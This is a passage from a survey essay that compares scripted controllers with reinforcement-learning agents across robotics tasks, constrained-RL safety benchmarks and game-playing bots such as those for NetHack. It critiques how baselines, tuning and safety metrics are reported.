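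The test slightly favors the script. A PD loop turns the target angles into motor torques, and in the published code it reads the true joint angles from the simulator. The script therefore depends on sensors, but not on the one that failed. SAC's weakness was also easy to reduce, because SAC learned to ignore the failed sensor when it was trained with noise on that sensor.

In the same study, Raffin and colleagues also tested both controllers on a real cat-sized, four-legged robot with springs in its joints. In simulation, SAC walked at 0.81 m/s and the oscillators at 0.55 m/s. On the real robot, SAC reached only 0.04 m/s, while the oscillators reached 0.36 m/s, the fastest walk recorded for that machine. SAC had learned jerky, high-frequency commands that the motors couldn't follow and that could have damaged them. However, the researchers deliberately trained SAC without varying the simulated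 physics, a step normally used to prepare a policy for a real robot. The result is a fair warning about plain RL, but it is weak evidence of how SAC would perform if a team took such precautions.

### Scripted skills in robot football

In *Learning Agile Soccer Skills for a Bipedal Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Haarnoja, Moran and colleagues (2023) trained an agent to play one-against-one football on the Robotis OP3, a humanoid robot 51 centimetres tall. During training, they changed the friction, added weights and delays, and pushed the robot at random. Agents trained without these measures fell every one or two steps on the real robot.

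The baseline was the set of skills available for the robot. The team tuned walking and turning on the real robot with a grid search over step length, step angle and step time, and adjusted the joints where the robot lost its balance. The scripts for kicking and getting up have no adjustable parameters.

| Skill on the real robot | Script | Learned agent |
|---|---|---|
| Walking speed | 0.20 m/s | 0.57 m/s |
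| Turning speed | 0.71 rad/s | 2.85 rad/s |
| Time to get up | 2.52 s | 0.93 s |
| Ball speed, standing kick | 2.07 m/s | 2.02 m/s |
| Ball speed, kick with run-up | not tested | 2.77 m/s |

The abstract reports that the agent kicks 34 per cent faster than the script, but this compares the agent's kick after a run-up with the script's kick from a standing start. When both kick from a standing start, their kick speeds are about equal.

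Tuning can improve a cautious script only so much. The standard walk keeps the robot's weight over its feet and its soles nearly flat, while the learned agent leans forward and pushes off from the edge of the foot. Haarnoja and colleagues cite a better script by Bestmann and Zhang, who optimised the kind of walking controller that leading robot football teams use. In simulation, it walked at 0.45 m/s and turned at 2.01 rad/s. If those speeds carried over to the real robot, the learned agent would still be ahead, but the choice of a weaker baseline would account for about two-thirds of the reported gain in walking speed and three-fifths of the gain in turning. They might not carry over, because the simulated motors were unrealistically powerful.

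The table of skills doesn't include falls or breakages, but both strongly influenced how the agent was trained. Early versions kicked and walked so hard that they broke gears in the robot's knees. Others leaned so far forward that they were faster in simulation but fell over on the real robot. The team added a penalty for high forces in the knees and a reward for staying within 11.5 degrees of upright. The final agent rarely broke a knee gear, though its hip joints still came loose and needed regular maintenance. In 50 trials on the real robot, it got up and kicked the ball every time and scored 29 goals. This is decent evidence of reliability, but the scripts had no matching trial.

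The learned agent also relied partly on its baseline, since it learned to get up by practising poses taken from the scripted routine. When the team left out this stage and rewarded only goals, the agent rolled along the ground and knocked the ball in with its leg.

### A balloon controller already in service

Loon, a sister company of Google, used high-altitude balloons to provide internet access. The balloons had no engines to push them sideways, so a controller changed each balloon's altitude to find a wind blowing the right way. Each balloon could measure the wind only along its own path, so the controller had to rely on forecasts for the wind elsewhere.

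The existing controller, StationSeeker, was a strong baseline. Candido (2020), in *Drifting Efficiently Through the Stratosphere Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, describes it as the result of many years of careful tuning and a decade of flight experience. He was Loon's technology chief and had worked on StationSeeker himself. The controller combined expert rules with a statistical model learned from data, so it wasn't purely scripted.

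The first test, over Peru in July 2019, flew one balloon under each controller, near each other, and the RL controller stayed closer to its target throughout. In the main test, RL controlled a group of balloons over the Pacific for 39 days and nearly 3,000 flight hours, aiming to keep them within 50 kilometres of a fixed point at a site where StationSeeker was known to do very well. According to Candido, the RL controller kept balloons in range more often and used less power. StationSeeker's balloons tended to rush towards the target, overshoot and turn back, while the RL controller let its balloons drift anywhere within range.

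That difference suggests a possible improvement to the script. Heading for the centre wastes energy if the goal is only to stay inside a circle, so an engineer could try making the script steer less strongly toward the centre once the balloon is in range. Candido doesn't say whether anyone tried this, but he does say that adding more to StationSeeker had become painfully complicated, which is a practical reason to prefer learning even if a better script exists.

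His account gives no percentages. *Seasonal Station-Keeping of Short Duration High Altitude Balloons using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that the RL controller was in range about 55 per cent of the time but gives no figure for StationSeeker. It also cites simulations in which success varied greatly with season and region, so percentages from different places are weak evidence of which controller is better. Loon put a separate safety layer around its network, so any safety record from the flights would reflect both the network and that layer.

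The abstract of *Autonomous navigation of stratospheric balloons using reinforcement learning* says that the difficulties of the task rule out conventional control. That claim seems too strong, because StationSeeker had been steering the fleet. Loon closed in 2021, but researchers have continued with both approaches. *High-Altitude Balloon Station-Keeping with First Order Model Predictive Control* (2025) applies a conventional method to the same task, using a model of the system to plan ahead.

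### Finding a sofa in a stranger's home

Gervet, Chintala and colleagues (2022), in *Navigating to Objects in the Real World*, tested a wheeled robot in six unfamiliar homes, where it had to find objects such as a bed or a toilet. They compared three systems on the same 60 tasks.

The classical and modular systems both recognise objects with a trained network, mark them on a map, and plan a path with a standard algorithm. They differ only in how they choose where to look next. The classical system follows a scripted rule and goes to the nearest unexplored area, while the modular system uses a network that learned in simulation where objects tend to be. The third, end-to-end system has no map and uses one large network to turn camera images into movements.

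| System | Success in simulation | Success in real homes | Collisions per task | Collisions per 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classical | 78% | 80% | 5.6 | 5.6 |
| Modular | 81% | 90% | 4.7 | 5.0 |
| End-to-end | 48% | 23% | 14.6 | 10.9 |

The collision averages are calculated from the study's list of individual runs. The end-to-end system collided about twice as often per step as the others, so its longer runs explain only part of its higher total. A task counted as a failure after more than 20 collisions, so even successful runs often included a few. This may be acceptable for a light robot in a living room, but a 90 per cent success rate does not mean that 90 per cent of runs were safe.

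Gervet and colleagues report that the success rate of end-to-end learning fell from 77 per cent in simulation to 23 per cent in real homes, but the two figures come from different versions of the system. The version that scored 77 per cent in simulation failed all ten of its tasks in a real home. The team tried four versions there and chose the best, which had scored only 48 per cent in simulation and went on to produce the 23 per cent figure. The four versions ranked in almost the opposite order in the real home, so simulation was arguably a worse guide to real performance than the reported drop suggests.

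The modular system's lead over the classical one is uncertain. It succeeded in eight tasks where the classical system failed, and failed in two where the classical system succeeded. McNemar's test gives a p-value of 0.11, so a scripted search rule may be nearly as good. Both systems did far better than the end-to-end system, probably because maps of real homes look much like maps of simulated ones, while the camera images differ.

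*CL-CoTNav* (2025) still describes modular systems as easier to transfer to real robots, and says end-to-end systems need a lot of data and are poor at remembering where they have been. It nevertheless uses an end-to-end model, trained on both images and text, because modular systems depend on accurate maps.

### Squeezing between boxes

The BARN Challenge is a yearly contest in which a small wheeled robot has to cross a dense field of obstacles. Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Autonomous Ground Navigation in Highly Constrained Spaces*, report on the third edition. Teams first competed in 50 hidden simulated courses, with ten runs on each. A run scores zero if the robot hits anything or fails to arrive. Otherwise its score is

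$$s = \frac{OT}{\text{clip}(AT,\; 2\,OT,\; 8\,OT)},$$

where $AT$ is the time taken and $OT$ is the time that the shortest path would take at full speed. The clip keeps $AT$ between twice and eight times $OT$, so successful runs score between 0.125 and 0.5. A robot that arrives at top speed in one run out of four and crashes in the rest scores as much as one that always arrives slowly.

The finals used real courses built from cardboard boxes, with only a few centimetres to spare on each side.

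| Team | Kind | Simulation score | Course 1 | Course 2 | Course 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiCS-KI | imitation with scripted check | 0.476 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| AIMS | scripted | 0.472 | 2 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| EIT-NUS | not described | 0.380 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| MLDA_EEE | scripted | 0.248 | 3 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 0 of 5 |

The winning team trained its network to copy the program that had won the year before. The team added noise to that program's commands while recording it, so the data would include recoveries from small errors. In simulation, the network scored higher than the program it copied. For the real courses, the team added a check that detects obstacles in the robot's immediate path and makes the robot slow down, turn on the spot or reverse. Nobody ran the network on the real courses without the check, so it's unclear how many of the ten successful runs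 depended on it.

Simulation scores predicted the results of the finals poorly. LiCS-KI and AIMS were almost tied in simulation, but on the real robot LiCS-KI succeeded in ten runs and AIMS in five. Xiao and colleagues think a software bug may have hurt AIMS. MLDA_EEE had the lowest simulation score of the four teams but came second, perhaps because it adjusted its settings during the real runs. Only AIMS completed the hardest course, taking about two minutes each time, while the winner crossed the easier courses in about half a minute. With five runs per course, this is only weak evidence that slow, careful driving works better in very tight gaps.

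### Racing drones, and the choice of objective

Drone racing research compares RL with optimal control, which is a stronger baseline than a fixed formula. In optimal control, engineers specify a physical model of the drone and an objective to minimise. In the usual version, model predictive control (MPC), a solver computes the best commands for the next few moments, the drone carries out the first one, and the process repeats.

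Song, Romero and colleagues (2023), in *Reaching the Limit in Autonomous Racing*, compared an RL policy with two controllers of this kind at flying through a series of gates as quickly as possible. Trajectory tracking computes the fastest possible flight in advance and tries to follow it moment by moment. Contouring control follows a path but sets its own timing.

| Test | Tracking: lap time, success | Contouring: lap time, success | RL: lap time, success |
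|---|---|---|---|
| Simple simulator | 4.92 s, 44% | 5.03 s, 76% | 5.14 s, 100% |
| Realistic simulator | none, 0% | 5.34 s, 20% | 5.26 s, 100% |
| Real drone | none, 0% | 5.54 s, 50% | 5.35 s, 85% |

In the simple simulator, RL was the slowest of the three methods but the only one that never failed. On the real drone, it was faster and more reliable than the other two.

These rows show the optimal controllers at their most aggressive, though. The fastest possible flight uses full thrust nearly all the time, which leaves nothing in reserve for correcting errors. In earlier work, the tracking controller had flown the same track with a lower thrust limit and finished every time, in 6.12 seconds. Contouring control had averaged 5.8 seconds after an expert tuned it at the track for reliability. On the real drone, RL was about three-quarters of a second faster than the cautious tracking controller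 but failed 15 per cent of the time. A company that had to pay for the drones might well choose the slower controller.

Song and colleagues then asked why RL did better, with two experiments. First they trained RL on the tracking controller's own cost. It followed the planned flight less accurately than MPC did, so RL wasn't the better optimiser. Next they used the same RL algorithm with two different objectives. The policy trained to follow the planned flight failed in the realistic simulator. The other policy passed every gate, using this reward:

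$$r_k = \|g_k - p_{k-1}\| - \|g_k - p_k\| - 0.01\,\|\omega_k\|$$

Here $g_k$ is the centre of the next gate, $p_k$ is the drone's position and $\omega_k$ is its rotation rate. The drone earns reward for getting closer to the gate by any route. After a disturbance, it can head for the gate from wherever it is, while a tracking controller tries to return to a schedule that may no longer be possible. They conclude that RL won because it had a better objective.

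The experiments support this well, but the two objectives differ in more than one way. The gate reward also subtracts 10 for a collision, while the tracking cost has no collision term. Some of the gain in reliability may therefore come from penalizing collisions. The gate reward is also too irregular for a standard MPC solver, so nobody could test optimal control with the gate objective. As a partial substitute, an automatic search could choose the thrust limit and the contouring weights, which an expert set by hand, based on how well the drone passes the gates. Kunapuli and colleagues tuned their drone controller on the agent's reward in a similar way.

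The RL policy later beat three professional pilots, including a former world champion. A motion-capture system gave it almost perfect information about its own position, and it reacted with less delay than the pilots could. On a more powerful drone, it completed 15 laps without a crash, but that is still consistent with a true failure rate of up to 18 per cent per lap.

Researchers in this area now largely treat the question as settled. *Race to Recovery* (2026) calls RL the strongest demonstrated approach for racing and drifting, ahead of both MPC and expert humans. It cites the first policy to beat the best human lap times in the car-racing game Gran Turismo. That policy was rewarded for progress along the track and penalised for hitting walls. The paper points out that contouring control pursues the same objective. This complicates the explanation from drone racing, because RL's advantage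 in Gran Turismo would have to come from optimising the goal directly, without a planner in between.

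## Benchmarks for reinforcement learning under safety constraints

The reward in the drone-racing study subtracted 10 points for a collision. Ray, Achiam and Amodei, in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, argue against putting safety into the reward this way, because nobody can tell in advance how safely an agent will behave under a given penalty. If the penalty is too small, the agent learns unsafe behaviour, and if it is too large, the agent may learn nothing. They prefer constrained RL, in which the designer sets a separate limit on harm instead of penalising it in the reward. Several widely used benchmarks now take this approach, and most of them compare learned agents only with other learned agents.

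### A limit instead of a fixed penalty

At every step, the simulator returns a reward $r_t$ and a separate cost $c_t$, where cost means harm rather than money. The agent has to solve

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t r_t\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t c_t\Big] \le d.$$

The limit $d$ applies to the average episode, so an agent can meet it and still have some very bad episodes.

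The usual way to solve this is the Lagrangian method, which gives cost a price $\lambda$ in units of reward. Writing $J_r$ and $J_c$ for the two expected sums, the agent maximises $J_r - \lambda (J_c - d)$ while a second rule adjusts the price. OmniSafe's *Lagrangian Methods*, the documentation of a software library for safe RL, gives that rule as

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\; \lambda + \eta\,(J_c - d)\big),$$

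where $\eta$ is a step size. The price rises while the agent exceeds the limit and falls once it is below. The next table works through five updates with invented costs, a limit of 25 and a step size of 0.01.

| Update | Average cost | Excess over the limit | New price $\lambda$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65 | +40 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 55 | +30 | 0.70 |
| 3 | 35 | +10 | 0.80 |
| 4 | 20 | −5 | 0.75 |
| 5 | 15 | −10 | 0.65 |

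Suppose a shortcut earns 3 extra points of reward but takes the robot through a danger zone for five steps, each with a cost of 1. After the first update, the total penalty for the shortcut is 2 points, so it is worth taking. After the second, the penalty is 3.5 points and it isn't. If the average cost stays at 15 for one more update, the penalty per unit of cost drops to 0.55 and the shortcut is worth taking again, so the agent's behaviour can swing back and forth around the limit. With a step size of 0.1, the first update would have set the penalty per unit of cost at 4, and the agent might have learned to avoid the whole area, including any goals in it. OmniSafe warns that the method is sensitive to both the step size and the initial penalty per unit of cost.

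*Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces part of the problem to the objective, which is linear in $\lambda$ when the policy is fixed, so the best $\lambda$ is either zero or the maximum allowed. The update rule for $\lambda$ adds up past errors, like the integral term in a drone's PID controller. In an older remedy drawn from scripted control, *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (2020) adds the proportional and derivative terms, so a hand-written controller with a few gains regulates the network's training.

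### Safety Gym

Ray and colleagues released Safety Gym in 2019. It has 18 constrained tasks in which a simulated robot has to reach a series of goals, press the right buttons or push a box to a target. The robot is Point, which turns and drives on a flat floor; Car, which has two driven wheels; or Doggo, which has four legs. It should avoid marked danger zones, fragile vases, pillars, wrong buttons and moving objects. The layout changes every episode. Every step with an unsafe contact counts equally, however hard the contact is. Episodes last 1,000 steps, and an agent counts as safe if it averages no more than 25 unsafe steps per episode, or 2.5 per cent.

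The results below are averages over all 18 tasks, divided by the scores of ordinary PPO. TRPO is a predecessor of PPO, and CPO is a constrained version of TRPO that recalculates the penalty from scratch at each update.

| Algorithm | Reward | Cost above the limit |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, ignoring cost | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| TRPO, ignoring cost | 1.09 | 1.13 |
| CPO | 0.78 | 0.59 |
| TRPO with Lagrangian | 0.33 | 0.02 |
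| PPO with Lagrangian | 0.24 | 0.03 |

The Lagrangian methods nearly met the limit, and CPO did not. This reversed a result from the 2017 paper that introduced CPO, which also had Achiam as lead author. However, the Lagrangian agents gave up most of the reward. On the Doggo tasks, PPO with the Lagrangian earned 0.0 times the reward of PPO alone. A robot that never moved would also have earned about zero reward, and it would rarely have touched anything. Under the paper's ranking rule, any agent that meets the limit beats any agent that breaks it, so the motionless robot would probably outrank PPO.

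### Safer than an agent that ignores cost

The PPO agent in that table never received the cost signal, so its training gave it no incentive to avoid hazards. *CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026), a faster benchmark of the same type, includes an episode in which PPO drives straight through the danger zones and reaches 33 goals, while a constrained agent steers around most of the zones and reaches 31. The constrained agent is much safer than PPO, but almost any controller designed to avoid the zones would be too. Bista also writes in his textbook that constrained agents are expected to beat unconstrained PPO on violations, so he recommends adding a safety filter and a rule-based safety controller to the comparison.

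*Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang et al., 2023), which introduces the successor to Safety Gym, reports that PPO-Lagrangian cut costs by 98 per cent on six running tasks and lost only 45 per cent of the reward. The tasks reward speed but set a speed limit as the constraint. Ordinary PPO incurred 36 to 38 times the permitted cost on four of the six because it had trained to run as fast as possible. The 98 per cent reduction therefore mostly shows that an agent trained with a speed limit will keep to it.

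The navigation results are weaker. PPO with the Lagrangian stayed within the limit on 14 of the 20 tasks in the main table, but on seven of those 14 it earned less than 15 per cent of PPO's reward. On one, where a racing car has to push a box, its reward was negative, so a car that never moved would probably have scored higher.

All sixteen algorithms that Ji et al. provide are learning methods. Ray et al. and Tomilin et al. also report only learned agents, and *Bullet-Safety-Gym* (Gronauer, 2022) compares five learning algorithms. I found no published score for a scripted controller on Safety Gym or its successors.

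An obvious candidate is a potential field, a decades-old method in robotics, which steers the robot as if the goal attracted it and the hazards pushed it away:

$$\mathbf{F} = \hat{\mathbf{g}} + k \sum_{i:\,d_i<d_0} \Big(\frac{1}{d_i} - \frac{1}{d_0}\Big)\,\hat{\mathbf{n}}_i$$

Here $\hat{\mathbf{g}}$ points to the goal, $\hat{\mathbf{n}}_i$ points away from hazard $i$, and $d_i$ is the distance to it. An engineer chooses the strength $k$, the range $d_0$ and a driving speed. The robot's simulated lidar reports the goal and each kind of hazard separately, so the script would need no extra information. Ray and colleagues describe Point as particularly easy to control for navigation.

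The rule has well-known faults. The robot gets stuck where attraction and repulsion cancel out, and the rule doesn't get it behind a box it needs to push. Doggo would also need a scripted walking gait. But the rule could well be a strong baseline on the goal tasks with Point or Car, and changing $d_0$ would show how much reward the script loses as it becomes more cautious.

A script would also have an advantage on Safety Gym's third measure, the average cost over all of training. Ray and colleagues point out that standard RL algorithms have to keep experiencing unsafe events to learn about them. A potential field needs no training, so it would incur cost before deployment only while its three numbers were being tuned.

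Comparisons between constrained learners are more informative than comparisons with PPO, but they also lack a simple scripted baseline. *Accelerating Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constraint-mismatched Baseline Policies* (Yang, Rosca and colleagues, 2021) reports ten times fewer violations and 40 per cent more reward than earlier methods. The "baseline policies" in the title are policies the agent learns from, and the earlier methods are other learning algorithms.

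### A benchmark with classical control

*Safe Learning in Robotics*, a 2021 review, says that existing RL environments had no common interface for RL and controllers that use a model of the machine. The review announces a benchmark to fill this gap, and *safe-control-gym* (Yuan, Hall and colleagues, 2021) describes it in full. The benchmark's tasks are to balance a pole on a moving cart and to fly a simplified quadrotor that moves only vertically or within a vertical plane. The software supplies the equations of motion to any controller that can use them.

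The simplest classical controller is the linear-quadratic regulator (LQR). It applies the command $u = u_{\text{ref}} - K(x - x_{\text{ref}})$, where $x$ is the state and $x_{\text{ref}}$ the desired state. Solving an equation gives the gains $K$ that minimise a weighted sum of squared errors and squared control effort, assuming the machine behaves linearly near its target. The benchmark can use the negative of this sum as the RL reward, so that LQR and the learned agent optimise the same objective.

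The benchmark also includes model predictive control (MPC) and GP-MPC, a hybrid that starts from an approximate model and learns a correction from data. Yuan and colleagues deliberately gave GP-MPC a model with badly overestimated parameters.

| Controller | Model knowledge | Training data | Task performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| LQR | correct equations, linearised | none | balances the pole well; large errors on the quadrotor's path |
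| GP-MPC | equations with wrong parameters | about a tenth of what RL needs, or less | close to LQR on the pole |
| PPO | none | about 1,000 simulated seconds to match GP-MPC before any learning | ends up level with GP-MPC on both tasks |
| SAC | none | similar to PPO | ends up level with GP-MPC on the pole |

LQR did not perform best on every task. It had trouble with the quadrotor because its linear model is inaccurate in aggressive manoeuvres, and PPO eventually matched a controller that was given most of the physics at the start. Having a physics model mainly reduced the data needed. It also seemed to help when the pole's length changed, which affected LQR and GP-MPC less than it affected the RL agents.

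Yuan and colleagues measured safety as the share of time each controller spent breaking a constraint while balancing the pole. Ordinary PPO broke constraints less often as it trained but never did as well as GP-MPC. PPO with a safety layer that corrects its commands eventually did about as well as GP-MPC but needed far more training data. The researchers then gave the quadrotor a path that went outside its permitted area. GP-MPC stayed inside the area, even though this meant deviating from the path, while linear MPC with the wrong parameters and PPO with the safety layer handled the conflict less well.

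These are small systems with known equations, which suits the model-based controllers. Yuan and colleagues present the results as a demonstration, say that careful tuning was beyond the study's scope, and attribute some of the differences in behaviour to the controllers' different objectives. The study is therefore better evidence about data requirements than about which controller is safest, but it does show that a safety benchmark can include both kinds of controller.

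### Safety filters and how to test them

The safety layer is an example of a runtime safety filter, which sits between a controller and the machine and changes a command only if it would be unsafe. A common version uses a control barrier function, a quantity $h$ that is positive when the machine is safe and zero at the boundary. The filter replaces the controller's command $u_{\text{c}}$ with the nearest command that keeps $h$ from falling too fast:

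$$u = \arg\min_{u'} \|u' - u_{\text{c}}\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \dot h(x,u') \ge -\alpha\,h(x)$$

If a robot must stay at least half a metre from a wall and $s$ is its distance from the wall in metres, then $h = s - 0.5$. With $\alpha = 1$ per second, its speed towards the wall can't exceed $s - 0.5$ metres per second. When the agent commands 1 m/s at a distance of 2 metres, the filter does nothing, because the limit there is 1.5 m/s. At 0.7 metres, it cuts the same command to 0.2 m/s.

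With this filter, even a controller that picks speeds at random would never hit the wall, provided the model of the robot is right. So when a learned agent with a filter has no violations, the agent may have contributed nothing to the safety. Researchers should test a random or motionless policy, a script and the learned agent, each with and without the filter. If all the filtered versions are equally safe, the safety comes from the filter, and the agent's only possible contribution is doing the task better. Counting how often the filter intervenes would also help, since an agent that needs constant correction depends more on the filter's model being right.

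Published tests usually compare a learned agent with and without a safety filter. Yuan and colleagues do this for PPO with a safety layer, and *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* (2026) also tests its learning agent with no safety mechanism. Both comparisons show that the filter matters, but neither tests it on a controller that hasn't learned anything. Le Large and colleagues come closest to doing so with their stricter emergency brake, which prevented a similar number of collisions whether the planner behind it was scripted or learned.

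### Retuning the learned baselines

A tuning gap can arise as easily between two learning algorithms as between an agent and a script. Tomilin and colleagues compared seven safe-RL methods and ordinary PPO on eight tasks at three levels of difficulty, with ten seeds each. A method wins a task if it earns the highest reward among those that stay within the cost limit.

| Method | Tasks won, of 24 | Share of tasks within the limit |
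|---|---|---|
| P3O (rising penalty) | 8 | 71% |
| FOCOPS (restricted updates) | 6 | 83% |
| CRPO (alternates between reward and cost) | 3 | 58% |
| PPO with Lagrangian | 2 | 96% |
| PPO, ignoring cost | 2 | 12% |
| PPO with PID Lagrangian | 1 | 79% |
| PPO with fixed penalty | 1 | 50% |
| PPO-Sauté (tracks its remaining cost budget) | 1 | 25% |

They then varied the settings. Reducing PPO's clip, which limits the size of each update, from 0.3 to 0.1 raised the rewards of P3O and both Lagrangian methods on a box-pushing task from between 25 and 34 to about 81. All three overtook FOCOPS, which had been among the strongest methods on that kind of task. In these sweeps, ordinary RL settings such as the clip affected reward much more than the safety-specific ones did, while costs mostly stayed near the limit. A new safety method could therefore appear to beat PPO with the Lagrangian just because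 its inventors kept an unsuitable clip for the baseline.

This makes it harder to interpret claims like the one in *SB-TRPO* (2025), which proposes a new method and reports that PPO with the Lagrangian "often collapses" on difficult Safety-Gymnasium tasks. The collapse may be real, since SB-TRPO aims for a stricter kind of safety than an average limit of 25. But without a sweep of the baseline's settings, readers can't tell how much of the collapse comes from the baseline method itself.

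*Probabilistic Option Shielding* tests six fixed penalties, from 0.1 to 1.0, and a grid of cost limits and step sizes for the Lagrangian method. It selects the fixed penalty with the fewest violations, but for the Lagrangian method it considers only settings that solved the task. The first rule could select a penalty so harsh that the agent does very little, which would make the fixed-penalty baseline look worse than it needs to. The paper publishes the whole sweep, so readers can apply a different rule.

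Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, traced the trade-off between reward and cost on eight tasks. They found that performance was highly sensitive to the Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$ and that the chosen cost limit changed how the methods compared, so a result at a limit of 25 may not hold at 10. Two agents can also incur different costs under the same limit. In one of Tomilin and colleagues' tests, a Lagrangian version of SAC received less reward than Lagrangian PPO on two tasks, but its costs were 5.4 and 0.4, while PPO's were much closer to the limit of 25. The comparison could turn out differently if both agents incurred similar costs.

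Rankings also change between benchmarks. In *HASARD* (2025), where agents work from images, the PID version of the Lagrangian method was most often the best, but it ranked first on only one of the 24 tasks in CRAX. CPO failed to meet the limits in Safety Gym but was among the most stable methods in *SafeOR-Gym* (2025), which covers industrial planning problems. Different implementations of the same method can also give different results on the same task. Ji and colleagues ran three implementations of CPO on a running humanoid, and the implementations earned 0.71, 0.36 and 0.05 times PPO's reward.

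Results also vary with the random seed. Tomilin and colleagues found that the 95 per cent confidence interval extended about 40 per cent either side of the mean with three seeds, the number used in Safety Gym, and 22 per cent with five. On two tasks, the first three runs happened to agree closely and gave a narrower interval than 20 runs did.

### What these suites are for

The benchmarks' designers could reply that a scripted controller doesn't serve their purpose. OpenAI's 2019 announcement of *Safety Gym* describes the suite as a way to measure progress towards agents that respect safety constraints while they train. The tasks are deliberately simplified, and solving them has no practical value in itself. Researchers want to know which algorithm to use on problems where no one can write a good rule, and a potential-field controller that performs best with the Point robot wouldn't help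 them choose. Ray and colleagues likewise included unconstrained PPO only to show that doing the task well doesn't automatically make an agent safe.

I think this is a good defence of the suites as tests of algorithms. If two methods train on the same tasks with equally careful tuning, the comparison is valid whether or not a script would beat both. But this defence doesn't support the further claim that learning is a safer way to control such a robot. That claim needs a comparison with other ways of controlling it.

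A script would be useful even for comparing algorithms, because it would show how hard the tasks are. On the Point tasks in Safety Gym, TRPO with the Lagrangian earned 57 per cent of PPO's reward and almost met the cost limit. That result would point to a weakness in the algorithm if a three-parameter rule earned 90 per cent within the limit, but it would be impressive if the rule earned only 30 per cent. Tomilin and colleagues' full evaluation took two weeks on one graphics card, and running a finished script on the navigation tasks would probably add a few minutes.

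## Scripted bots and learned agents in games

The constrained-RL suites lack scripted baselines, but competitive games have plenty. Programmers have refined some of these scripts, usually called bots, for years, and competitions run them against learned agents under common rules. Games also involve long tasks with a clear-cut failure, because the character dies or the side loses. Games reveal little about physical safety, since a loss harms nobody and an agent can lose millions of times in training. They are better suited to testing how well scripts and learned agents perform when one mistake among thousands of decisions can end the run.

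### The NetHack Challenge

In NetHack, a dungeon game drawn in text characters, the player has to descend about 50 levels, retrieve an amulet and return to the surface. Every game has a new dungeon, and death is permanent. *Insights from the NeurIPS 2021 NetHack Challenge* (Hambro, Mohanty et al., 2022) describes a competition that accepted both trained agents and hand-written programs. Entries had to play every type of character, including weak ones such as the tourist, and each finalist played 4,096 games. The organizers ranked entries by number of wins and then by median score. No entry came close to winning a game, so the median score decided the result.

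In the NetHack Challenge, hand-written bots took the top three places. The best, AutoAscend, had a median score of 5,300, nearly three times that of RAPH, the best entry in the neural track. RAPH was a hybrid that used a trained network for fighting and hand-written rules for everything else. *NetHack is Hard to Hack* (Piterbarg, Pinto and Fergus, 2023) reports a larger gap between scripted and neural approaches, more than a factor of four, presumably because it leaves out hybrids. AutoAscend's median is still only a little above beginner level, and winning human games average almost 7 million points.

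AutoAscend keeps a record of the map, the monsters and its belongings. Its programmers divided the rules into strategies, and a more urgent strategy can interrupt a less urgent one. Combat interrupts exploration when a monster appears, and emergency healing interrupts combat. In combat, the bot scores each of 34 options and takes the highest. It can move, hit, shoot or zap a wand in any of eight directions, wait, or write "Elbereth", a word that keeps weaker monsters away. The bot eats fresh, safe corpses until it is full, turns to stored rations if it gets hungry, and prays only when it is about to faint from hunger, at most once every 500 turns.

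The top bots were scripts in the sense that people wrote their rules, but they often ran to many thousands of lines of code, far more than a script with a few dozen adjustable numbers. The script writers could also build in facts from the game's community guides, such as the strength of each type of armour. Hambro and colleagues note that there is no clear way to give an RL agent that knowledge. However, the neural track had two working baselines to build on, while the script writers started from nothing.

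Some NetHack entries protected weak characters by keeping them on the top level, away from dangerous monsters, much as a driving agent can avoid collisions by staying parked. But staying there probably also contributed to the many deaths from starvation.

### Copying AutoAscend

Piterbarg and colleagues tried to close the gap by training networks to imitate the winning bot, AutoAscend. They modified it to record which of its eleven strategies had chosen each action, and collected about 3 billion steps from almost 110,000 games. Their network first predicted the strategy, then used a separate part of the network for that strategy to choose the key press. This raised the median score by 50 per cent over an ordinary imitation learner, which predicts the key press directly. Enlarging the ordinary network's output stage gave no improvement, so the gain came from the division into strategies and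 not from extra size.

A transformer, the type of network used in language models, raised the score further, as did RL after imitation. The best agents had median scores 127 per cent higher than previous fully neural agents when they learned only from recordings, and 25 per cent higher when they could also play. All of them remained well below AutoAscend. Piterbarg and colleagues found that scores rose so slowly with more data that data alone would not close the gap. However, they trained each network for only 48 hours on one graphics card, so much more compute might have raised scores more than their trend suggests.

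The length of the game makes imitation especially hard. AutoAscend's median game lasts about 27,500 steps. If a copy made one fatal mistake every 10,000 steps, it would survive a game that long only 6 per cent of the time. The copies may also have had less information, because they learned from the text display that human players see, while the simulator gives bots a fuller description of the game.

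### Language-model agents in the dungeon

Researchers now mostly score language models on NetHack with a different measure, called progression. It is based on the deepest dungeon level and highest experience level an agent reached, and on how often human players at that point went on to win. An agent that hurries downstairs with poor equipment can therefore score higher than its own chance of winning justifies.

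The best single game on the public leaderboard, by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, reached 20.6 per cent. *PRO-LONG* (Fox, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gave GPT-5.6 a complete log of its game and tools to search the log with code, and the model's best first game reached 25.7 per cent. When agents could play the same dungeon five times and keep the log, the best game reached 40.8 per cent. The average best of five was 24.5 per cent with the log and 13.5 per cent without it, so much of the 40.8 per cent came from luck and knowledge of that particular dungeon.

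Ready-made scripts also help language models. In *Up and Down the Abstraction Ladder*, Cupiał, Tuyls and colleagues (2026) gave 14 models a set of 78 skills written as code, such as exploring a level or fighting at close range. The model picks a skill, and the code presses the keys until the task is finished or something unexpected happens.

| Average over 14 models | Single key commands | Skills |
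|---|---|---|
| Progression | 0.69% | 1.98% |
| Game score | 84 | 318 |
| Cost per game | $4.35 | $0.59 |

GPT-5 reached the fourth dungeon level in 84 per cent of games with the scripted skills and in 3 per cent without them. Across two smaller models, RL training increased the depth reached 7.2 times as much with the skills as with single commands. A good part of these hybrid agents' ability comes from the scripts.

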